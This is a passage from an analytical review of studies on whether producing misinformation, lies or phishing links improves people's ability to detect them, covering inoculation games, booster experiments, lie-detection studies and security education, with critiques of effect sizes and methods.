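About half of the players never wrote any misinformation. The Journalists wrote rebuttals, so they resemble McGuire's active students more than forgers. Tang and colleagues pooled the two roles when they reported the test scores, so the gain could have come from either role. The role may have mattered little, at least for noticing one tactic. Of the 35 players who mentioned emotional manipulation in the interviews, 18 were Influencers and 17 were Journalists. Both roles also got instructions, hints and reactions from the five citizens, and saw everything their opponent wrote.

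The Influencers' comments do show what people might learn by writing misinformation. One Influencer was struck by how little it takes to start a rumour. Another had believed they could recognise information with an agenda, and now realised how easily someone could fabricate it. But these lessons are about how common fakes might be, and a person can learn them without getting better at spotting fakes. The lessons could just as well lead people to distrust all information.

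The people who read the false posts became more confident that they could spot fake news, though their scores had not reliably improved. The players' confidence hardly changed. Spending an hour looking at posts already identified as fake may make spotting them seem easier than it is.

### Feedback after the game

The evidence that feedback helps is better, because some of it comes from experiments that changed little else. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments. Both developers of Bad News took part in the research.

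In the first, 191 people played Bad News and then rated 12 new posts. After each post, half of them learned whether it was real, whether their rating was right and which manipulation technique it used, if any. A week later, everyone rated the posts from the initial test again, without feedback. People who had received feedback earlier rated the fake posts 0.56 standard deviations lower and the real ones 1.03 higher than people who had not. Among those who had received no feedback, the game had lowered ratings of the fake posts by only 0.14 standard deviations and barely changed ratings of the real ones.

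The second experiment, with 321 people, tested the parts of the feedback separately. Compared with the game alone, telling people whether they were right or wrong lowered their ratings of fake posts by 0.35 and raised those of real posts by 0.47. When people also had to name the technique behind each post, their ratings of fake posts fell by only 0.21, which is within the range of chance, and those of real posts rose by 0.41, about as much as with the simpler feedback. Leder and colleagues suggest that guessing the technique may have distracted people from judging the post. The result raises a doubt about training built around learning the techniques, as Bad News is.

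Another version showed people the "correct" rating, which was always 1 for a fake post and 7 for a real one. It produced the biggest changes (0.71 and 0.74), but it also taught people to use the ends of the scale. Almost half of this group's ratings of fake posts were the lowest possible. So some of the change may come from more extreme ratings rather than better detection, the problem that Higham and colleagues described.

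The other four experiments used Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game in which the player tries to divide a peaceful town. The researchers added a short exercise at the end, with four or five headlines and a comment on each answer. In Harmony Square, the gap between ratings of real and fake items widened by d = 0.02 without the exercise and by 0.57 with it, compared with 0.07 and 0.30 in Bad News. Without the exercise, players of both games lost trust in real news as well as fake (by 0.32 and 0.19 for the real items), whereas players who did the exercise gained trust in real news.

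These figures should be discounted somewhat. The researchers could not assign players to the two versions at random, so they compared people who had played in different weeks or months. The benefit is also smaller on the area under the ROC curve, the more reliable measure of discrimination. With feedback, it improved by d = 0.39 in Harmony Square, but by only 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 in the three Bad News experiments, and one of the 0.06 gains was not statistically significant. The tests also included few real items, with three in each set in the first two experiments and two in the largest one.

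Still, the two randomised experiments leave little doubt that the game with feedback worked better than the game alone. They can't show that the game was needed, because all the participants had played it first. Leder and colleagues acknowledge that a feedback exercise by itself might raise scores too, though they describe earlier research on this as mixed. They defend the game mainly on the grounds that hardly anyone would volunteer to sort headlines for its own sake. That is a good reason to keep a game in a public campaign, but it is less relevant to an employer who can require staff to do the exercise.

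### Judging messages without making any

A World Bank trial in Jordan, *Find the Fake* (Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), did test a game that gave players feedback without having them produce misinformation. The trial recruited people through Facebook adverts, and 2,851 of them completed the study on WhatsApp. Players read messages from various characters, said whether each one was spreading misinformation, and learned whether they were right. The lessons covered emotional language, false experts and doctored images or documents.

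One group played the full game, which included both misleading and harmless messages, and a second played a shorter version without the harmless ones. A third group saw infographics about roughly the same techniques, a placebo group saw infographics about road safety, and a control group went straight to the test. In the test, people judged six headlines about COVID-19, three of them misleading, and said how likely they were to share two more. The table shows each treatment's effect compared with the placebo, in standard deviations.

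| | Full game | Short game | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating misleading headlines as misinformation | +0.16 | +0.31 | +0.04 |
| Rating other headlines as misinformation | −0.22 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Telling the two apart | +0.29 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Willingness to share a misleading headline | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Willingness to share another headline | −0.03 | −0.26 | −0.12 |

Players of the full game got better at judging both misleading and harmless headlines, and they stayed about as willing as before to share harmless ones. Players of the short game flagged more misleading headlines than full-game players did, but they got no better at recognizing harmless ones and became less willing to share anything. A test with only misleading headlines would therefore have favored the short game. Both games had players judge messages and gave them feedback. The full game mainly added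 practice with harmless examples, although it also took longer (a median of 10 minutes compared with 7).

People who practise writing fakes see only fakes. The headline writers in India wrote only misleading headlines, and Tang and colleagues' readers saw 40 posts, all false. If the pattern in Jordan holds elsewhere, such training will tend to make people suspicious unless they also work with genuine material. A phishing course, for example, might have students write real IT department notices as well as fraudulent ones.

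The trial is large but has several weaknesses. The completion rate was about seven percentage points higher in the infographics group than in the full-game group, so the players who finished may have been unusually patient or analytical. Only 40% of the infographics group passed all three attention checks, so the comparison is partly between people who were paying attention and people who weren't. Participants took the test immediately after the training and judged whether headlines used "misinformation techniques", which is close to what the game had just taught.

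The sample was also younger, more educated and more male than Jordan's population, and the games' effects were no longer significant after the researchers weighted the results to match the population. Dugas and colleagues attribute this to people who are rarely online, of whom the sample had few, though weighting also makes estimates noisier. The trial shows that the game helped the kind of people who answer an advert for it, but leaves open whether it would help others. It offers limited but clearer evidence on the question of this section, because participants improved by about 0.3 standard deviations without producing any misinformation.

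### Whether writing a falsehood persuades the writer

Writing misinformation could also do harm, because people who argue for a position tend to move towards it. In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King had students give an informal talk defending a view they had been assigned, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards that view than the listeners' did. The listeners had heard the same talk, so this is close to a yoked comparison of producing a message with receiving it, and the added effect of producing it was to persuade the speaker.

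Writing an argument can also persuade the writer. In *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, Miller, Wozniak and colleagues studied psychology students who held mistaken beliefs about the subject. Some wrote an essay defending the scientific position, and others read one. Writing changed more students' minds than reading or ordinary teaching did. The position was true in this study, but the method does not depend on that. A student who writes a persuasive case for a false cure is doing much the same exercise and might come to believe it.

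The reason it works is less certain. Writing an essay takes both effort and invention, and either might change the writer's mind. In a later experiment on role playing, people shifted towards a position they had been told to argue for, even though they never gave the argument. The researchers' explanation was that people look at the other side's evidence more open-mindedly when they expect to argue for it. If they are right, writers are most likely to come to believe a falsehood when the evidence for it looks good at first, as it often does with health rumours.

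There are two reasons to expect less self-persuasion in misinformation training. Players of Bad News know that the aim is to deceive, whereas Janis and King's speakers defended views that might have been right. Fake headlines are also short enough to write without thinking through a case for them. Self-persuasion is more worrying for the Influencers in Tang and colleagues' game, who spent four rounds finding reasons to trust an untested remedy in a region where many people already use traditional medicine.

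A writer who already half believes the claim may be at more risk, and some training lets people choose their own topic. Harrop and colleagues tested whether Bad News players choose topics that suit their politics, such as police brutality for the left or rising crime for the right. Among 472 players, political views did not predict their choice of topic.

The experiments described here do not directly measure the risk that people who write misinformation persuade themselves of it. The writers in India improved at judging headlines in general, and Bad News players become more doubtful of fake posts, so neither exercise seems to make people more gullible overall. But self-persuasion would mainly affect belief in the claim a person wrote about. Someone who spends ten minutes inventing reasons why a vaccine is dangerous could become a little more worried about that vaccine and more sceptical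 of every other headline, and a test that used only other headlines would detect only the scepticism. To detect any such effect, researchers would have to ask writers about the claim they had promoted, before the exercise and some weeks after it, and ask the same questions of people who had only read what they wrote.

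## How long the resistance lasts and how far it carries

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of training them. But people need the skill to last until they encounter an attack, perhaps months later, and to work on attacks unlike the training examples. Researchers have tested Bad News and similar treatments for both. They found it difficult to measure how long the effect lasts, because testing people also helps them remember.

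### Three months, with regular tests

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) reports three experiments in which Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed people who had played Bad News. In one, 151 people played either Bad News or Tetris. They rated 18 fake posts and three real ones before the game, straight after it, and one, five and thirteen weeks later. In another, 194 people did the same but had only one follow-up, after nine weeks.

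The table shows the average ratings, on a seven-point reliability scale, for the people who completed every test. The ratings come from *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020).

| | Before | Straight after | 1 week | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thirteen-week experiment** | | | | | | |
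| Fake posts, Bad News (58 people) | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.48 | | 2.49 |
| Fake posts, Tetris (60) | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.31 | | 3.20 |
| Real posts, Bad News | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.25 | 5.09 | | 5.18 |
| Real posts, Tetris | 5.85 | 5.87 | 5.69 | 5.66 | | 5.47 |
| **Nine-week experiment** | | | | | | |
| Fake posts, Bad News (54) | 3.14 | 2.64 | | | 2.90 | |
| Fake posts, Tetris (56) | 3.41 | 3.34 | | | 3.32 | |
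| Real posts, Bad News | 4.62 | 4.23 | | | 4.60 | |
| Real posts, Tetris | 4.69 | 4.57 | | | 4.52 | |

In the thirteen-week experiment, the Bad News players' ratings of fake posts fell by 0.53 points more than the Tetris players' did, and the gap was still 0.53 at the end. In the nine-week experiment, the gap shrank from 0.42 to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant.

The likely reason is that, by their last follow-up, people in the thirteen-week experiment had already taken three tests since the game, while those in the nine-week experiment had taken one. This comparison was not randomised, though. The two experiments recruited different people (nearly everyone who gave an age in the nine-week one was between 18 and 24), and the groups were small.

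People who see the same posts five times might also repeat their earlier answers. To check this, the researchers ran a third experiment in which everyone played Bad News and then rated a new set of posts a week later. The 87 people who finished rated fake posts 2.83 on average straight after the game and 2.79 a week later, so the researchers ruled out memorised answers. But the rating for emotional language rose from 2.34 to 3.08, above its level before the game, while the rating for impersonation fell from 2.97 to 2.38. Each of these ratings came from a single post, and the experiment had no Tetris group, so the stable average could partly be luck in the choice of posts.

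The effect that lasted thirteen weeks seems to have been mostly suspicion. The Bad News players also trusted the real posts less at every later test. In the ROC figures Seabrooke and colleagues list for this experiment, averaged over all four tests after the game, discrimination rose by a non-significant 0.12 and bias towards "false" by 1.40. Maertens and colleagues consider their measure of real news unreliable because it rests on so few posts. That objection is fair, but it also means the experiment could not have shown that players' discrimination improved. By the end of the nine-week experiment, players' trust in real posts had returned almost exactly to its starting level.

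### Text, game and video over a month

A later project avoided most of the repeated testing by giving different people the test at different times. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. They compared three kinds of inoculation:

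- a text about climate change, which prepared readers for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about its cause
- Bad News
- a 30-second video about emotionally manipulative language

Some people also received a booster, a second treatment about nine days after the first. The table shows effect sizes compared with control groups, and positive numbers mean more resistance.

| | People | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
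|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,825 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 674 | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 2,220 | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

(The video's first figure comes from a larger group of 5,703, many of whom later dropped out.)

The three tests measured different things, so their results don't show that text works best over a month. The readers of the text estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. Their lesson had covered the scientific consensus, so anyone who remembered that could do well without detecting anything. Bad News players rated the reliability of posts on many subjects, but the result counts only their ratings of misleading posts, so players who had become more suspicious of all posts would also score better. The video's viewers rated how manipulative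 posts were, and their score was the difference between their ratings of manipulative and neutral wordings of the same news. This test comes closest to measuring discrimination, though it measured whether viewers noticed emotional wording, not whether they could tell true posts from false ones.

Inoculation researchers have often expected the effects of active treatments such as Bad News to last longer, because people put more thought into them. The game's quick decline doesn't support this, but it isn't strong evidence against it. Nearly half the people due for the 29-day test dropped out or missed it, leaving an average of 135 in each group instead of the planned 220. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which a game's effect outlasted a text's when both taught manipulation techniques. The effect of the climate change text may have lasted because of its specific content rather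 than its format.

Maertens and colleagues compare the decline to a forgetting curve, steep at first and then flatter. Some inoculation theorists had instead predicted that resistance would grow for a few days as people absorbed the lesson. The text lost about half its effect in eight days. At that rate, the effect would have fallen to about 0.07 by day 29, but it was 0.28. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because there are only three data points, with wide margins of error. An organisation planning refresher training could still reasonably expect much of the loss to come in the first week or two.

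### What boosters restore

The researchers argue that resistance lasts as long as people remember the lesson, and that motivation matters mainly because it helps them remember. In all three formats, people who remembered more also resisted more. Boosters that repeated the content improved memory but did not reliably increase motivation.

The effects on resistance itself are less clear. Reading the climate text twice had an effect of 0.48 at day 29, compared with 0.28 for reading it once, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Bad News booster was a five-minute extra chapter in which players chose three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing more practice at making attacks. Players who got the booster remembered the lesson better than those who had played only once (d = 0.54), but their ratings of misleading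 posts did not differ reliably from the control group's.

The video experiment compared three boosters: a repeat of the original video, a second explanation of the techniques without the warning, and an emotional warning without any explanation. At day 29, the effects were 0.25 for the repeat, 0.44 for the explanation and 0.26 for the warning, compared with 0.23 for people who had seen a single inoculation video and got no booster. The result for the explanation fits the memory theory, but the result for the repeat fits it poorly. The repeat improved memory at least as much as the explanation did (0.33 for the repeat, 0.27 for the explanation), yet it left people hardly better at spotting manipulation than those who got no booster.

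Memory and resistance could also be linked without either causing the other, because attentive people are likely to remember more of a lesson and to judge posts more carefully. The researchers assigned the boosters at random but couldn't control how much each person remembered.

### Why a test works as practice

Everyone in the video experiment had already taken the test once, immediately after the first video, which greatly affects how to interpret the 29-day result.

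Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of that first test in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*. In an experiment with 503 people, some watched an inoculation video and judged social media posts straight away, while others watched it and judged none until two days later. At two days, those who had taken the immediate test were better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.416), but those who had not were no better (d = 0.010). A second experiment with 673 people, using a game instead of a video, gave very similar results and found that the immediate test had strengthened people's memory of the lesson.

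A test straight after training also serves as practice, because people have to recall what they have just learned and decide whether it applies to an unfamiliar post. When researchers test the same people again a month later, the result therefore reflects both the training and that practice. Giving a control group both tests does not separate the two effects, because its members have no lesson to rehearse.

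Several claims about how long the resistance lasts apply to people who also had a test or practice after the training. The abstract of Maertens and colleagues' 2025 paper states that video inoculation can remain effective for a month. According to the paper's discussion section, the effects of the game and the video lost statistical significance within two weeks without a booster, and the immediate test is a form of booster. The three-month result for Bad News likewise comes from people who played the game and then practiced regularly. A single test was apparently not enough to make the effect last that long, since players in the nine-week experiment had also taken one straight after the game.

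This is discouraging for a public campaign, because someone who sees a 30-second advert about manipulation rarely takes a test afterwards. The figure of 0.010 is therefore more relevant, though an experiment of that size could have missed a small benefit. An employer can more easily schedule a short quiz every few weeks. Giving people the correct answers would probably help further, since Leder and colleagues still found a benefit from feedback a week later.

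None of these experiments isolated the effect of making attacks. They give some evidence that rehearsal makes a lesson last, but no evidence that playing the attacker does.

### Real posts, and falsehoods without the tricks

Lasting resistance is of little use if people can spot only the kind of example they trained on. Most tests of Bad News used posts that the researchers had written to display its six techniques. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) used misinformation that had circulated online.

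In their first experiment, 1,216 players rated nine posts before and after the game. Six were real examples of misinformation, each using one of the techniques, one was a false post about the coronavirus, and two were genuine news items. After the game, players rated the seven false posts as less reliable (d = 0.37). They also rated the genuine items as slightly less reliable (d = 0.10), so the gap between the average ratings for genuine and false posts grew a little.

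The second experiment tested for cross-protection, meaning resistance to kinds of attack that the training did not cover. Its false headlines did not explicitly use any of the game's techniques. The 968 players rated four true and four false headlines before the game and eight different ones after it. Belief in the false headlines fell by d = 0.10, and belief in the true ones did not change. The researchers concluded that the game gives partial cross-protection.

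That average combines two groups, and neither showed the pattern it suggests. Half the players saw headline set A first and set B afterwards, and the others saw them in the reverse order. Ratings on the seven-point scale changed as follows.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| Set B, then set A | +0.05 | +0.32 |

Players who rated set A before the game and set B after it believed both true and false headlines less the second time, while those who rated the sets in the opposite order believed true headlines more. The simplest explanation is that the headlines in set A, true and false alike, were more believable. The researchers warn of such effects. Comparing ratings of the same set by people who had and had not yet played avoids the problem. People who had played believed the false headlines in set A less than people who had not (d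 = 0.20), but believed those in set B about as much (d = 0.03).

ROC analysis removes most of what remained of the main result. For the posts that used the game's techniques, discrimination rose by only 0.02, while bias towards "false" rose by 0.37. The players had become more suspicious, which accounts for almost all of their apparent resistance to viral misinformation. For the headlines that did not use the techniques, discrimination rose by 0.13 with set A and 0.05 with set B.

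The evidence for cross-protection is only a gain of perhaps a tenth of a standard deviation, in an experiment without a control group. If players learned the techniques and some of that knowledge carried over, they should have improved most on posts that used the techniques. The measured gain was instead larger on the other posts, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The two experiments also used different posts, and players rated how reliable a post was in one and how accurate a headline was in the other. The players might have started reading more carefully in general, or there might be no real gain.

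A better test would teach people one technique, such as impersonation, and then see whether they could spot another, such as conspiracy theories. Roozenbeek and colleagues call for this kind of research. Their own players had learned all six techniques, so the experiment could not separate the effects of learning each one.

### Conditions outside the experiment

Roozenbeek and colleagues do not think the small loss of trust in real news is a major concern. Players still rated the genuine items as fairly reliable, and even good news outlets make mistakes, so some caution is healthy. But how much harm suspicion does depends on how much of what people see is false. In the nine- and thirteen-week follow-up experiments from 2021, 18 of the 21 posts were fake. As Seabrooke and colleagues point out, most people see more true news than false in everyday life, so extra scepticism about true news could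 easily do more harm than good.

How added suspicion affects accuracy depends on the share of headlines that are false. For the imaginary readers used earlier to explain response bias, it did not lower accuracy when half the headlines were false. If only one headline in twenty is false, the same added suspicion lowers their accuracy from about 70% to 56%. For a phishing filter or a code reviewer, the share of attacks is usually far smaller than one in twenty.

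Real attackers can also change their methods. Once many people have learned to distrust emotional headlines, a propagandist can write calm ones. The headlines without the game's techniques give a rough idea of how well players would resist such a change, and even by the ordinary ratings, players resisted them much less than the posts that used the techniques. No one in these experiments wrote new misinformation to get past trained readers, so the experiments probably overstate how well the training would hold up against an attacker who knew about it.

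Outside an experiment, people also have to notice an attack without anyone asking them to look for one. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed where they could like or share posts. Partway through, they watched either a roughly 90-second version of the inoculation video about emotional language or an unrelated video. The researchers then recorded which posts participants liked and shared and how long they looked at each one.

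The table shows what happened to sharing in the four experiments that used the video.

| What the feed contained | People | Effect of the video on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real tweets, 120 posts | 953 | None detected |
| Real tweets, 80 posts | 962 | None detected |
| Invented posts using five manipulation techniques, and neutral ones | 951 | None detected |
| Invented posts about emotional manipulation only | 966 | Less sharing (d = 0.16) |

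The video reduced sharing only when the feed matched what the video taught. When the feed also included posts that used other techniques, such as personal attacks, the effect was no longer detectable. The video had no reliable effect on likes in any of the four experiments, and the results for viewing time were inconsistent.

These results count against claims that a short video will change what people do online, but they are weaker evidence about detection. Sharing is an indirect measure of detection, since someone can see that a post is manipulative and share it anyway, perhaps to complain about it. Emotional language in a real tweet is often honest, and ignoring it would not be an improvement. And the experiments tested a video, so they don't show how people who had practised making misinformation would behave.

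*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result from a field study of 22,632 YouTube users, but its test was easier. Users who had seen an inoculation video were better at recognising manipulation techniques. As Wang and colleagues point out, the researchers measured this by showing users an invented post and asking directly about the technique in it. The users watched the video in their normal surroundings, but they knew from the question what to look for.

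How much this weakness matters depends on the detector. Someone scrolling through a feed isn't prompted this way, so Wang and colleagues' experiments are the better guide for them. A security analyst or a person reviewing an AI system's code already knows to look for attacks, so the direct question is more realistic for them. Both groups still face the problems that attacks are rare and attackers can adapt.

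## Liars, phishers and security students as detectors

Fifteen minutes of playing Bad News gives people very little practice at deception. Some people have years of practice at lying, and some courses teach students to attack computer systems over many sessions. If making attacks trains people to detect them, practised liars should be good at catching lies, and students who build phishing links or look for ways to break into computers should be good at spotting such attacks. People who write with AI every day might also be good at spotting AI-written text.

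### Good liars and good lie detectors

The best-known evidence about liars comes from an experiment that Gordon Wright and two colleagues published in 2012 as *You can't kid a kidder*. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes the method. The 51 participants sat in groups of five or six strangers and filled in a survey of their opinions on topics such as banning smoking in public places. They then took turns speaking for about 20 seconds on one of the topics. A card told the speaker whether to give their real opinion or the opposite one, and everyone else marked the statement as a truth or a lie. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge would each win £50.

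Everyone played both roles, so the researchers could calculate two d′ scores for each person. One measured how well the person told other people's lies from their truths. The other measured how well the group told that person's lies from their truths, so a good liar had a low score. The two scores had a correlation of −0.348, so people whose lies were harder to detect tended to be better at detecting lies. The link was modest, with variation in one score accounting for about 12% of the variation in the other. With 51 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to nearly −0.6.

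The same group found a stronger link, a correlation of −0.471, in a second experiment with 75 people (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015, *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*). They note that two earlier studies, from 1979 and 1986, had found no reliable link, although the later one came close to finding one. Neither study let the liar and the judge interact, and Wright and colleagues think the skill may work best face to face.

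A link this strong is surprising when the judges were so poor. In the second experiment, they were right 51.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, 117 people who judged videos did slightly better, at 55.7%, but their individual scores were very unreliable, so someone who did well on some of the videos might do badly on the rest. Such noise usually weakens correlations. The judges in the group game may have differed more consistently. Each of them judged 64 statements, and their scores had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points, compared with the 6 or so expected if they had all been guessing. This suggests that some people really were better judges than others, although some of the extra spread could come from groups that happened to contain worse liars.

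### A common ability or the result of practice

Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that both skills come from practice or vigilance in everyday life. On this view, people who lie or watch for lies build up a sense of how deception works and can use it in either role. That may be right, but the correlation would look the same if practice had no effect on either skill.

In the first experiment, for example, people hesitated for an average of 6.5 seconds before lying and 4.6 seconds before telling the truth. The better liars tended to show a smaller difference in both experiments, though in the first the pattern was too weak to rule out chance. Someone who is good at judging timing could hide their own hesitation and notice other people's, even if they had hardly ever lied. Motivation could also produce the link, because people who badly wanted a prize would probably try harder in both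 roles. Or being good at detecting lies could make people better liars, because they learn from other liars' mistakes. General intelligence seems a less likely explanation, since neither skill was related to IQ, but only 31 people took the IQ test.

The experiments offer two small clues about whether practice helps. In the first, the researchers found no difference in performance between people who made 10 statements and people who made 20. This is weak evidence that practice doesn't help, because a few extra minutes of lying would add little to a lifetime's experience.

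The other clue is that people who considered lying more acceptable were better liars in the second experiment (r = −0.245 with how detectable their lies were). Wright and colleagues suggest that they may get more practice by lying more often. If that practice also taught them to detect lies, they should have been better judges, but accepting lying had essentially no relationship with detecting it (r = −0.022). However, the practice explanation would predict a correlation of only about 0.1, which an experiment with 75 people could easily miss.

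These experiments measured skills people already had. To find out whether lying improves detection, researchers would have to train people to lie and compare them with yoked controls.

### Offenders and prisoners

Prisons offer a rough test of the practice theory, because people there may have had more opportunity to lie and be lied to. Some earlier studies had found that offenders were better than other people at telling true messages from false ones. Schindler, Wagner and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate that finding in *Are Criminals Better Lie Detectors?* In their first study, with 76 men, offenders did significantly worse than students. In their second, with 175 men, offenders did about as well as clinic staff. The two studies combined showed no significant difference between offenders and others.

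A Romanian team led by Andreea Turi and Laura Visu-Petra has since used the group game from *You can't kid a kidder* with 80 inmates of a maximum-security prison and 60 people from the general community. Dolan (2025) describes the results in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*. Better liars in the community sample were also better lie detectors, although the link was not very strong, and there was no significant link among prisoners. The prisoners were also less accurate at detecting lies overall, and those who scored higher on deceitfulness were even less accurate.

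The community result is useful support for Wright and colleagues' finding because it comes from a separate team. Whether prison removes the link is less clear. Correlations in samples this small have a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3 either way, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Prisoners are an imperfect test of practice for other reasons too. They differ from other people in education, health and much else, and some are in prison because their lies failed. The results are still evidence against the simple idea that experience of deception makes people good at detecting it, although repeat offenders were slightly better at detecting lies than other prisoners. The inmates also tended to believe statements, as the community participants did, even though they lived among people they had reason to distrust.

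### Building phishing links

The phishing studies test the question more directly because some participants made attacks while others only judged them. Phishing also follows clear rules, whereas a divisive headline may be true or false. A website's owner has to register one part of its address, called the registrable domain, but a phisher can put a famous company's name almost anywhere else in the address. People who know which part matters can identify many fakes with confidence, so learning the attacker's tricks should help more here than it does with news.

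In *Exploring and Evaluating Different Game Mechanics for Anti-Phishing Learning Games*, Roepke, Drury and colleagues (2022) compared three games that taught players how web addresses work and how phishers manipulate them. In the creation game, 48 people built phishing links to fit a given task, such as making a fake Amazon address with the company's name in a particular position. They combined ready-made pieces and could later type their own, and the game checked whether the result fitted the task. In the analysis game, 40 people sorted links by the trick they used, with a separate category for harmless links. In the decision game, 45 people sorted links only into phishing and harmless.

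Players of the sorting games learned straight away whether each judgement was right, while players of the creation game learned only whether they had built the link correctly. The study therefore compares practice at building links with practice at judging them plus feedback on each judgement. The sorting games also gave players more experience with harmless links.

Before playing, everyone judged 20 links, 13 phishing and 7 harmless. Afterwards they judged the same links and 10 new ones. The average scores were as follows.

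| | Creation | Analysis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.2% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| After the game, same links | 75.5% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| After the game, new links | 83.8% | 85.3% | 85.8% |

All three groups improved, but the creation players improved least on the links they had seen before. They gained about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), while the analysis players gained a full one (d = 1.01). This was partly because building links takes time, so the designers had left several types out of the creation game. When the researchers compared the groups only on types that all three games had covered, and adjusted for earlier scores, they found no significant difference. But the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

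The results are more informative when separated by type of link. *Analyzing and Creating Malicious URLs* (Drury, Roepke and colleagues, 2022) gives the percentage of correct answers for each type in the same study. The "before" column combines all three groups, and the later columns include the new links.

| Type of link | Games that covered it | Before | Creation | Analysis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
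| Company's name with a word added | All | 70.7 | 83.3 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Company's name with a different ending | Creation | 60.9 | 79.2 | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| Company's name in front of the real domain | All | 71.1 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| Company's name after the real domain | All | 94.7 | 93.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Random characters | Analysis, decision | 86.5 | 66.7 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Numerical address | Analysis, decision | 82.0 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 100 |
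| Company's name with an extra character | Analysis, decision | 44.4 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Company's name with altered characters | Analysis, decision | 42.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |
| Company's name with a character missing | Analysis, decision | 83.5 | 89.6 | 97.5 | 91.1 |
| Address in disguised code | None | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Harmless | All | 74.1 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 88.2 |

The first row has the strongest result in favor of making attacks. All three games covered links that add a word to a company's name. People who had built such links caught 83.3% of them, while people in the two games that only involved sorting links caught 67.5% and 70.0%. But the creation players were more likely to call harmless links phishing. Combining the two error rates gives a d′ of roughly 1.8 for the creation game, 1.5 for the analysis game and 1.7 for the decision game, so most of the creation players'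 lead over the decision players disappears once false alarms are counted.

The creation players also did best on links with a different ending, but only their game had covered those. They had no advantage on the other two types of phishing link that everyone had learned about.

Some of what they learned seems to have carried over to types they had not built. They got better at noticing extra or altered characters in a company's name, though less so than the people whose games had covered those tricks. However, they got only 66.7% of random-looking links right, compared with 86.5% for the three groups together before the games. They may have come to think of phishing as imitation after spending the session imitating companies, and so taken a meaningless string of characters to be harmless, but this is a guess. The first test also contained only one link of this type. Drury and colleagues did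 not test whether the differences between the games were significant for particular types.

The study also lacked a group that played no game, so some of the improvement could come from taking the test twice. The researchers assigned players at random but tested the decision group six months after the others, so only the comparison between the creation and analysis games is properly randomised.

After three months, 63 of the 133 people took the test again. Players of the creation game scored 75.4% on the original links, not significantly better than their 69.8% before playing. Players of the analysis and decision games scored 81.2% and 77.4%, both significantly better than before. Everyone had also taken a test straight after the game, which probably helped them remember, as it did in the misinformation experiments.

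Players who created links ended up less confident than the other groups. Their confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.7 on a six-point scale, while the other groups reached about 5.0. Roepke and colleagues suggest that the creation game may have seemed harder, or that the other players may have overestimated their accuracy. If the second explanation is right, making attacks might have a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure, because people who know their limits are more likely to ask for help with a doubtful link.

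Links are only one part of phishing, and putting a web address together is much simpler than inventing a pretext and writing a convincing email. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Roepke, Drury, Peess and colleagues, 2022) describes a later game in which players either create phishing emails from templates or mark the suspicious parts of emails. The preliminary evaluation measured the game's usability, so it does not show which activity makes people better detectors.

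### Teaching students to attack

University security courses often go much further than a game. In some, students break into practice systems or compete in teams that attack each other's computers while defending their own. Mink and Freiling (2006) asked the question in the title of their paper, *Is Attack Better Than Defense?*, and Martin Mink later tested it for his doctorate.

For *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (a comparison of approaches to teaching IT security), Mink (2009) designed two introductory courses, one focused on attack techniques and the other on protection. Both included theory and practical work on subjects such as network security and malware. At the end, Mink tested the students' knowledge and awareness of security and gave them a practical test, scored partly on the security flaws they found.

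The results favoured the course on attacking, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Mink concluded that a firm answer would need more data. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) also reports a tendency in favour of teaching attacks. Its abstract omits the warning about significance, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily think the result is firmer than it is.

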